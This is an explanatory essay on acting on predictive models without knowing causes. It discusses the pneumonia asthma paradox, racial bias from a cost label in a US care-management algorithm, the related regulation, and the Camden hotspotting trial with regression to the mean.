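# Acting on statistical patterns without knowing their causes: cases from health, policing and welfare, and lessons for AI advice

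## Why predicting an outcome differs from changing it

A predictive model is a formula that a computer fits to past records to estimate something unknown about a new case, such as whether a patient will die or whether a benefit claim is fraudulent. Hospitals, courts, police forces and welfare agencies use such models to decide whom to treat, detain, watch or investigate. To choose an action, they also need to know what difference it would make, which is a question about causes. Statisticians have usually separated prediction, which deals with what tends to happen to cases of a certain kind, from causal inference, which deals with what would happen to them if somebody acted differently. An accurate model can therefore still be unfair to the people it scores, and using a model that is both accurate and fair can still leave nobody better off.

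### The pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s a group of American doctors and computer scientists wanted to find pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home, which costs less and is what most people with a mild case prefer. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) fitted eight kinds of model to the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia. About 11% of the patients had died. Each record held 46 facts from around the time of admission, including age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and any history of asthma.

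The models predicted survival well. The team fitted them to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352, counting how many of the patients each model rated most likely to survive had died. For each of seven models, only one or two patients had died in the tenth rated safest, a group of about 435. At every cutoff the team tried, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

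One of the methods produced rules that people could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule that this method found in one of the project's datasets: pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rule was true of the records. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the rule to choose whom to send home would have started with the asthmatic patients, who would then have lost the treatment that had reduced their risk.

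The pattern is solid, as Caruana and colleagues found it again when they fitted a newer kind of model to the 14,199 records. The evidence for the explanation is weaker. Rich Caruana, who had trained the project's neural network as a graduate student, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that he showed the rule to the project's doctors, who told him what had probably happened. Besides intensive care, they suggested that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. If early arrival accounts for much of the gap, an asthmatic who comes in early keeps some of the advantage even at home, but if intensive care accounts for it, sending that patient home could be fatal. Neither reason makes asthma protective, and records of hospital patients alone can't show how much each contributes.

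The team then had to choose a model for a possible trial on real patients. It compared the models on discrimination, which here means how well they ranked patients who died above patients who survived. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up one weight per factor, scored 0.77. On the other dataset, which had 14,199 patients, the network led by only about 0.02.

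The team still chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. The team knew ways to repair the network for asthma too, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried that it had learned other patterns nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home. The fear was reasonable, because the newer model, which draws a separate curve for each factor so that a doctor can inspect it, showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The newer model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so at least on this dataset, the team would no longer have had to give up accuracy for a model it could read.

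### What the forecast was a forecast of

A model's label is the recorded quantity it learns to predict. Here the label was death in hospital after whatever treatment the doctors had chosen. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) contrasts this with what the project needed, the risk of death if every patient received the same care. In *The risks of risk assessment* (2024), van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues call a forecast based on such a label a risk "under current care". It holds as long as doctors keep treating patients as they did when the data were collected.

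Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that their method assumed a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They had no records of patients treated at home, and a trial that sent people home at random would have been unethical. Instead, they suggested a trial that would give the model to some doctors but not others and compare how their patients fared. They warned that high accuracy was probably necessary for a useful tool but would not be sufficient.

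The usual tests of a model would not have exposed the false assumption. Discrimination measures only how well a model ranks cases by risk. Calibration measures how closely predicted rates match observed ones. In a well-calibrated model, an outcome given a 30% chance should occur in about 30% of those cases. A pneumonia model could pass both tests perfectly, because both compare its forecasts with what happened to patients in hospital.

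In his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the original model correct for actuarial use but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer that is setting prices, or putting money aside for the care of patients who survive, wants to know how many people will die given the care that hospitals actually provide. Asthmatic patients die less often under that care, so a model that includes the pattern will make better financial forecasts. Those forecasts depend on hospitals continuing to provide the same care. If hospitals began sending asthmatics home because of the model, the insurer's forecasts would become wrong too.

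### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes predicting an outcome from changing it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of outcome Y among the cases where X had the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone set X to x in every case. Someone can estimate the first by counting cases in past records, but estimating the second requires an experiment or assumptions about why X took the values it did.

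Imagine a hospital that has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients, half of them treated at home. The figures are invented.

| Patients | Where treated | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Hospital | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| With asthma | Home | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Without asthma | Hospital | 320 | 24 | 7.5% |
| Without asthma | Home | 480 | 48 | 10% |

Of the 500 people treated at home, 54 died, so P(death | home) is 10.8%. But doctors had kept nearly all the asthmatics in hospital. They make up 4% of the patients at home and 20% of all patients. If the hospital sent everybody home, the death rate would be 30% for the fifth with asthma and 10% for the rest:

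P(death | do(home)) = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

The same calculation for hospital care gives 6.6% by counting and 7% under the do-operator. A treatment effect is the difference between the outcome with an action and the outcome without it. Here the effect of sending everybody home is seven extra deaths per hundred patients, while the raw comparison gives about four.

The gap comes from confounding, a link between two things that arises because something else influences both. Asthma influenced where doctors treated people and how likely they were to die. The calculation assumes that nothing else influenced both, which is rarely a safe assumption with real records.

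A model trained only on the hospital rows, the only kind the real project had, will predict a 5% risk of death for asthmatics and 7.5% for everyone else, which matches the rule from the 1990s. But the death rate for asthmatics under do(home), meaning if they were sent home, is 30%. A hospital that sent home the patients with the lowest predicted risk would therefore start with asthmatics, for whom going home adds 25 deaths per hundred, and keep the other patients, for whom it adds 2.5.

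Confounding can also make a treatment look harmful. Researchers in New Zealand built a model of heart disease risk from the records of more than 400,000 people. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure drugs, and the model predicted a five-year risk of 11%. When they changed only the drug entry to "no", the predicted risk fell to 8%. She should still not stop taking the drugs. The prediction probably fell because earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model did not include, had led doctors to prescribe the drugs and had also raised patients' risk.

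Adding more variables to the model sometimes solves this problem, but it can also make the results more misleading. A British study of more than 17 million adults found that current smokers had a lower risk of death from covid-19 in a model that also adjusted for respiratory disease. Smoking causes respiratory disease, so the adjustment probably hid part of the harm from smoking. The researchers had warned against interpreting the model causally, but policy-makers at first took smoking to be protective. According to van Geloven and colleagues, France came close to leaving smokers out of its shielding policies.

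Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "causal Goodhart" for cases where someone tries to improve a goal by changing a measure that is correlated with it but doesn't cause it, and the goal doesn't change.

### Whether editing the model repairs it

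Caruana recommends letting a model learn everything in the data, then inspecting what it learned and correcting the parts that would be dangerous in use. He thinks dropping asthma from the data does not solve the problem, and he would rather keep such variables where people can see them. *Interpretability, Then What?*, a 2022 paper on editing models by hand, gives an example of a correction that removes the effect of asthma, so that the model gives asthmatic patients an average risk. The paper calls this edit conservative because one might argue that their risk should be higher than average.

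Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, object to this kind of patching. The model estimated how likely a patient is to survive with ordinary hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient is to survive without it. Changing the weight on asthma leaves that mismatch in place for every other factor. They agree that a readable model was valuable because it let people see the problem.

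Their objection seems right, and the invented table shows why. The average risk for asthmatics would be near 7%, but a doctor needs the 30% figure, which isn't in the hospital rows. Doctors would also edit only the weights that look strange. If a condition raised the risk of death slightly in hospital and enormously at home, its weight would point in the expected direction, and no doctor would think to change it. Still, the people who built the pneumonia models had no data on home treatment and could not ethically run a trial to get it, and a readable model at least let doctors veto the worst errors.

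Sometimes the records lack the data needed to answer the causal question. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave the example of a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. If the staff always follow the policy, the hospital's records will include no such patients who went without aspirin, so no model can learn from them what would happen to a patient without it.

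The problem has persisted in medicine since the 1990s. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that built models to predict how patients fare on a heart-lung bypass machine. All 58 used data only from patients already on the machine, but the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide whether to put a new patient on it.

### When a forecast is enough

Some decisions don't need a causal study. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue that economists had neglected a large class of decisions for which a good forecast is enough. In their example, someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. But a person who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is, because the umbrella has no effect on the weather.

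Their formula splits the value of a decision in the same way. Write X₀ for the decision, Y for the outcome and π for the payoff, which depends on both:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the decision, with the outcome Y held fixed. Calculating it requires a prediction of Y because, for example, an umbrella is worth more in heavy rain. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X₀, is how much the decision changes the outcome, and estimating it requires causal inference. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so this factor is zero and the decision requires only prediction. For rain dances, ∂π/∂X₀ is zero because a dance that brings no rain is worth nothing. The assumption in the 1997 pneumonia paper amounts to treating ∂Y/∂X₀ as close to zero for low-risk patients, as though hospital admission barely changed their outcomes.

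Kleinberg and colleagues offer hip and knee replacement as a real example of an umbrella problem. The operation is painful, recovery takes months, and a patient who dies within the year gets little from it. They predicted which of 98,090 older Americans who had the surgery in 2010 would die between one and twelve months afterwards. Overall, 4.2% did. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, the paper gives the share as 56% in the text but 43.5% in a table. They estimate that operating on other eligible patients instead of the riskiest tenth would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for people who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

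Even this example depends on some causal assumptions, including that the riskiest patients do not gain unusually much from surgery in the time they have. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this indirectly and found that visits for joint pain, physiotherapy and injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk. The model also learned only from people whom surgeons had agreed to operate on, but the simulation used it to score people who had not had the operation. If surgeons had turned some of them away because of frailty that did not appear in the insurance claims, the model would underestimate their risk of dying. The case for using the forecast is still fairly strong, and much stronger than in pneumonia, because the operation probably has little effect on who dies months later.

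*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug. Because the drug is supposed to change the outcome, the doctor needs to compare the patient's outcome with the drug, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). Nobody observes both for the same person. Researchers can estimate the average difference for people with characteristics X, written E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], but only under conditions that may not hold. People with each set of characteristics must have had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated, which the aspirin policy rules out. The records must also contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, but a judge's impression of a defendant's manner, for example, is unlikely to be in the file.

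Liu and colleagues argue that installing a predictive model changes policy, and that institutions should judge it by what happens to people afterwards. Most of the systems they discuss predict E[Y | X], the expected outcome for people with given characteristics, averaged over whatever the institution did in the past. If an agency then helps the people with the highest predicted risk, it is using risk targeting. Benefit targeting would help the people whose outcomes the agency expects to improve most, who may be different people. Liu and colleagues don't claim that benefit targeting is always better, because treatment effects are much harder to estimate than risks and an agency may have moral reasons to put the worst-off first. A forecast can also be enough when the help works well for nearly everyone who gets it. They suggest that cash for people in Los Angeles at risk of losing their homes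 could be such a case, provided the money is extremely effective.

Systems in use have had mixed results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising that drew on student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. In a large pilot for job-seekers, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the programme with the best estimated treatment effect, the quantity Liu and colleagues say matters, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

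Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) are more optimistic. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, they calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and in each case found large benefits at no net cost to the government. They take this as a reason to spend more on developing and testing such tools, but do not say that governments should expand the ones they studied. Still, both positions call for evidence on what happened after somebody used the forecast.

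### Four ways to go wrong

In health care, policing and welfare, institutions have made four mistakes in moving from a pattern to an action:

- They train a model on a proxy label, a quantity that stands in for the one that matters. A widely used care-management algorithm in the United States ranked patients by cost in place of illness.
- They select people for an extreme value, such as last year's highest hospital bills, and credit their programme with a fall that would have come anyway (regression to the mean).
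- They take data that their own earlier decisions produced as a picture of the world. The pneumonia records are one example, and arrest records, which depend on where police patrol, are another. Using the model can add to the distortion, because acting on a forecast may change the outcome it was about, which researchers call performative prediction.
- They find a real anomaly and explain it wrongly. An unusual benefit claim becomes a fraud, or a mismatch between two income records becomes a debt.

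## Health cost used as a measure of illness

American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes for people with several serious long-term illnesses. Patients who join get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. The staff are expensive and places are few, so health systems use commercial software to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

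Companies rarely let outsiders inspect these products, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, could see one product's inputs, scores and label, as well as what later happened to the patients. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The label, which the algorithm was trained to predict, was the cost of a patient's care, and the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

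### How the score decided who got help

The records came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. They included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All were insured, about 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers older people.

The software scored each patient by predicting their total medical spending in the current year, and the hospital treated this score as a measure of health needs. It based the prediction on the previous year's insurance claims, which gave age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs. The software's makers left race out of the inputs.

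The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received extra information from the patients' records and considered whether the programme would help them. Even a very high score did not guarantee a place. Only 1.3% of patients in the sample were enrolled, partly because the programme had other requirements, such as living outside a nursing home and staying on the same insurance plan.

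### Equal costs and unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients in two ways, by what they cost and by how ill they were.

| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Average active chronic conditions, all patients | 1.90 | 1.20 |
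| Average yearly cost, all patients | $8,442 | $7,540 |

Black and white patients with equal scores cost nearly the same, so the score was well calibrated for cost. But at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Earlier studies suggest that the gap in blood sugar alone would correspond to a 30% difference in death rates, although the team did not count deaths at this hospital.

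The last two rows of the table show the source of the problem. Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions on average but cost only 12% more. In the hospital's records, yearly spending was $1,801 lower for Black patients than for others with the same number of conditions, and $1,144 lower than for others with the same specific conditions.

A simple example, with invented figures, shows how a score can be right about cost and wrong about health. Suppose a year's care costs $2,000 per condition for White patients and $1,600 for Black patients, who get less of it. A perfect forecast of cost gives a score of $8,000 to a White patient with four conditions and to a Black patient with five. Write R for the score, C for cost and H for the number of conditions:

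E[C | R = 8,000, Black] = E[C | R = 8,000, White] = $8,000

E[H | R = 8,000, Black] = 5, but E[H | R = 8,000, White] = 4

If spending per condition differs between the groups, no score can be calibrated for both cost and health. Improving the cost forecast won't help, because it is already perfect in this example.

Leaving race out of the inputs didn't help either. A model given only the number of conditions each patient had would have scored equally ill patients the same and overestimated Black patients' costs. The real model was also given the previous year's bills, which already reflected the lower spending on Black patients. That is probably how it stayed calibrated for cost without race as an input.

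Since every patient had insurance, lack of coverage can't explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and child care, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and surgery in hospital, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some of them got care late.

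To estimate how many places were affected, the team ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above a cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those picked for automatic enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure became the study's best-known result, but it is a poor guide to what a better model would do. The simulation used each patient's actual number of conditions, which no model has in advance. It also only added Black patients and removed White patients, so a very sick White patient just below the cut-off could not gain a place.

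### Three labels for the same programme

In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models with the same method on a random two-thirds of their data, again excluding race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The team then tested the models on the remaining third of the data and looked at the patients above the 97th percentile of each score.

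| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

By the usual measures, all three models did reasonably well, even at predicting outcomes they had not been trained on. The Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high with the model of chronic conditions as with the model of total cost. For a hospital that mainly wanted to find its largest bills, predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost would have reduced the share of costs it caught from 16.5% to 12.1%. For a hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies, the choice would have made almost no difference, because the chronic conditions model caught 18.2% of avoidable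 costs and the total cost model caught 18.7%.

There were reasons to use cost. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the accuracy of ten widely used products, including this one. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Ziad Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is an efficient summary of a person's health needs, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning. But care-management programmes don't seem to reduce every kind of spending. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, they mainly prevent sudden crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. If so, even for a hospital whose only aim is to save money, avoidable cost is closer than total cost to what the programmes can change.

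The number of chronic conditions is a proxy label too. Doctors can only record a condition when they see the patient, and Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) despite being sicker. A model trained on diagnoses may therefore still underestimate how ill Black patients are. Other institutions also use proxy labels. Employers train hiring models on supervisors' ratings, for example, and child-protection agencies have trained risk scores on whether a child was removed from home.

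### How much the doctors corrected

Doctors reviewed many of the patients when deciding whom to enrol and could have favoured those whom the software's score underrated, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn the same number of people at random from each narrow band of scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the people in each band with the most predicted chronic conditions.

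The enrolled patients also had only 3.3% of the active chronic conditions in the sample, while choosing by predicted illness within the same bands would have reached 6.4%. This looks like poor judgement by the doctors, but it is hard to be sure because the simulations could not account for every administrative rule or for patients who declined. The hospital had also asked the doctors which patients would benefit from the programme, not which were sickest. Some doctors may have passed over very ill patients because they thought a care manager could do little for them. The study has no data on whether they were right.

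### What the manufacturer and the regulators did

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis, and took no money from the company. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured people, and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers then suggested keeping the inputs and training method but replacing the label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. With this change, the excess fell to 7,758, the 84% reduction in bias that news reports often quoted.

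This is good evidence that the choice of label caused most of the bias. It doesn't show that any patient became healthier, since the company had only recalculated scores on past data. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that they hoped the improvements would go into a future version of the product, which isn't evidence that hospitals later installed them.

Eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American. The magazine also suggested that the study might be weakened by having about seven White patients for every Black patient. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who was not involved in the study, replied that this was not a problem because it reflected the available data. She seems right about this study, since 6,079 Black patients are plenty for comparing averages.

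The researchers had not named the product, but New York's financial and health regulators identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that they did so in a letter to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019, a day after the study came out. The regulators told the company to show that the software was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* (Fox 5 NY). They called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not".

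### What US rules now require

On 6 May 2024 the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule on discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The rule covers "patient care decision support tools", which the government's online code of regulations (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024) defines as anything, automated or not, that an organisation uses to support clinical decisions.

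*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to hospitals and insurers, explains that they have been barred since July 2024 from discriminating through their use of such tools. Since 1 May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. The letter lists risk prediction and resource allocation among the relevant uses, so a care-management score appears to qualify.

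A rule about inputs works well for some tools. One formula for kidney function included whether a patient was Black, and its results led to fewer referrals to specialists and fewer places on transplant lists for Black patients. A hospital can find that input and switch to a formula without it. The letter also suggests testing whether a tool's output changes when a patient's recorded race is changed. The care-management score would have passed that test, because race was never an input and the harm came from the label. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) criticised the rule for not directly addressing implicit bias, which it considers responsible for much of the bias in health care AI.

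The rule may still apply to a tool with a bad label. The care-management score used age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify it and then reduce the risk of discrimination from its use. The wording does not limit this second duty to the characteristics the tool uses as inputs. One of the HHS Office for Civil Rights examples supports this broader reading. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, can give readings that are too high for patients with darker skin, even though nobody enters the patient's race.

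These duties still apply, although in October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that dealt with gender identity. The official notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force, including the section on decision tools.

A change that HHS announced in July 2026 may matter more. The department said it was ending liability for disparate impact under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The department will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. According to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, the department made the change without asking for public comment,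 and the provisions it removed included a ban on running programmes in ways that have a discriminatory effect. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped individuals from suing over disparate impact under these regulations, so the change mainly ends government enforcement.

The 2024 rule requires hospitals to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, so prohibitions removed from those regulations no longer apply under the rule either. The rule's own general ban on discrimination and its duties on decision tools remain. It is unclear how far the general ban covers unintended harm, such as the harm caused by the cost label, which Obermeyer and colleagues stress came from reasonable choices. State laws can go further, and New York's regulators had already said that intent did not matter under the state's law.

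HHS argues that the old provisions encouraged institutions to balance their numbers by race to avoid trouble. The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*, a response to a similar Justice Department rule, argues that discriminatory effects in health care will be harder to find and remedy. HHS's concern doesn't fit this case well, since the retrained models did not use race and a hospital could adopt a better label without sorting anyone by race. But someone had to compare Black and White patients to discover the problem, and hospitals now have less legal reason to do that.

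### Whether the neediest patients gain most

A hospital could replace cost with a better measure of illness, meet every regulatory requirement and still give places in the programme to patients it doesn't help. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that choosing the patients who would benefit most is a causal problem, because it requires estimating the programme's effect on each patient. Health systems avoid making this estimate by assuming that patients with the greatest needs benefit most.

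Write N for need, and Y(1) and Y(0) for a patient's health with and without the programme. The assumption is that the expected benefit, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | N], rises with N. If it does, ranking patients by need also ranks them by benefit, and risk targeting and benefit targeting pick the same people. A forecast is then enough, as in the umbrella problems that Kleinberg and colleagues described. (Obermeyer and his co-author Sendhil Mullainathan also worked on that paper.)

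The original score therefore depended on the assumptions that cost measures need and that need predicts benefit. The study showed that cost was a biased measure of need, and a better label corrects much of that bias. But changing the label doesn't test whether need predicts benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that all three of their labels could be justified as measures of likely benefit, although they select noticeably different groups of people.

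Benefit may not always rise with need. Someone with six advanced illnesses may end up in hospital whatever a nurse does, while someone with one badly controlled illness might avoid a stroke with a few phone calls and a change of drugs. Benefit may also differ between equally ill patients. If a Black patient gets less care because the clinic is hard to reach, a care manager who arranges transport could make a large difference. If the reason is distrust of the hospital, more calls from it might achieve little.

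The paper cites evaluations suggesting that these programmes generally work, but it doesn't estimate the effect of this one. The team's comparison between scores and health relied on the programme having little immediate effect on the health measures used, because the hospital gave out places according to the score and a large improvement among enrolled patients would have distorted the results. The team ran several checks and ruled out a large effect within the same year, though benefits could take longer or show up as fewer emergencies. Without an estimate of the effect, the 46.5% in the simulation and the 26.7% for the relabelled model are only shares of places, not measures of health gained. To measure how much a place improves health, a hospital would need to offer places at random to some of the eligible patients and compare them with the rest, as researchers did for one programme for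 very costly patients.

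## Whether help works best for those at highest risk

In the United States, 5% of people account for half of each year's health spending, and 1% account for almost a quarter. Hospitals and insurers have therefore tried to cut costs by finding these patients and giving them more help. Replacing a cost-based score with a better measure of illness can improve the search, but the help must still make a difference to the patients who get it. People who target help by risk assume that it makes the most difference to those at highest risk. Researchers have tested that assumption in health care, education and aid to the poor, and have often found it wrong.

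### The Camden trial

The best-known programme for patients with very high medical costs began in Camden, New Jersey, where 37% of residents lived below the poverty line in 2017. A local non-profit, the Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers, used daily hospital data to find people who kept returning to hospital, an approach known as hotspotting. The New Yorker published an admiring article about it in 2011, and the federal government later funded versions in other cities. Until a randomised trial reported its results in January 2020, the only evidence of the programme's effect came from two comparisons. One compared 36 patients' spending before and after the programme, and the other matched 149 patients at four newer sites with similar people outside it.

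*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of the programme, run in partnership with the Coalition. Between June 2014 and September 2017, recruiters enrolled 800 hospitalised adults. A random draw assigned half to the programme and half to usual care. All had been in hospital at least once in the previous six months and had at least two chronic conditions, along with other difficulties such as homelessness, drug use or mental illness. People who met the criteria made up less than 0.5% of Camden's population but accounted for 11% of its hospital spending.

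After patients went home, a team of nurses, social workers and health coaches visited them, went with them to appointments, sorted out their medicines and helped them apply for benefits. Patients received an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls, and half stayed in the programme for about three months or longer.

Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of patients in the programme were readmitted, compared with 61.7% of the control group. After adjustment for age, earlier hospital use and other characteristics, the readmission rate was 0.8 percentage points higher with the programme (95% confidence interval: 6.0 points lower to 7.6 points higher). The programme also had no detectable effect on days in hospital, hospital charges or deaths. Patients with three or more admissions in the previous year benefited no more than patients with two, although those groups were too small for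 a firm comparison.

A modest benefit is still possible, because the Camden trial could reliably detect only a fall in readmissions of about ten percentage points or more. But the result rules out an effect as large as those in earlier trials, where programmes for older patients leaving hospital cut readmissions by 15% to 45%.

Without a control group, the programme would have looked very successful. Among patients who received it, the share with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. Most of this drop is explained by the entry rules. Patients needed a recent admission to join, so the share before enrolment was bound to be about 100% and could only fall. It fell by about the same amount in the control group. When Finkelstein and colleagues instead used the period from 12 to 18 months before enrolment as the baseline,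 the share among the same patients rose by 29 points.

### Regression to the mean

Cases chosen for an extreme value tend to be less extreme when next measured, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Imagine a town where everybody averages one hospital admission per half-year, entirely at random. The number of admissions N then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of unrelated events:

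P(N = 0) = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368

P(N = 1) = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368

P(N ≥ 2) ≈ 1 − 0.368 − 0.368 = 0.264

A programme enrols everyone with two or more admissions. The town's average is 1, and people with exactly one admission contribute 0.368 of that. People with two or more must contribute the other 0.632, and dividing by their share of the population gives their average:

E[N | N ≥ 2] = 0.632 / 0.264 ≈ 2.4

In the next half-year they average 1 admission again, because they were never sicker than their neighbours. Their admissions fall by 58% without any treatment.

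Real patients differ in how ill they are, which makes the fall smaller. If half the town averages 0.5 admissions and the other half averages 1.5, the people with two or more in one period average about 2.6 in that period and about 1.3 in the next. The Camden control group averaged 0.75 admissions seven to twelve months before enrolment, 1.78 in the six months before it and 1.54 in the six months after, leaving out the stay during which they enrolled. Many of them clearly remained very ill, but recruiters had met them during an unusually bad period.

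A well-calibrated forecast allows for regression to the mean. In the imaginary town, it would predict one admission for everybody, whatever had happened to them in the previous six months. The mistake comes from assuming that, without help, people would have continued to do as badly as in their worst months. Finkelstein (2020) warns that studies of health programmes are especially prone to this mistake, because organisations often start such programmes in response to extremes, such as high spending or excessive prescribing.

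### What the Camden programme did change

In *The Camden Core Model RCT shows us a path forward*, published the same day as the trial, the Camden Coalition accepted that the programme had not reduced readmissions. It pointed out that the programme had other goals, such as better relationships between patients and doctors, which the trial was not designed to measure. It also argued that health care alone could not solve its patients' problems, and described newer work on housing and legal help. These are reasonable points, but the Coalition's director at the time had helped to plan the trial's analysis, with readmission as the main outcome, so it seems fair to judge the programme by its effect on readmissions.

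The researchers then investigated why it had failed. The staff may not have connected patients with doctors, or those connections may not have kept patients out of hospital. A later update to the AEA RCT Registry's *Health Care Hotspotting* (2014) records that the team linked 561 of the patients to data from Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes.

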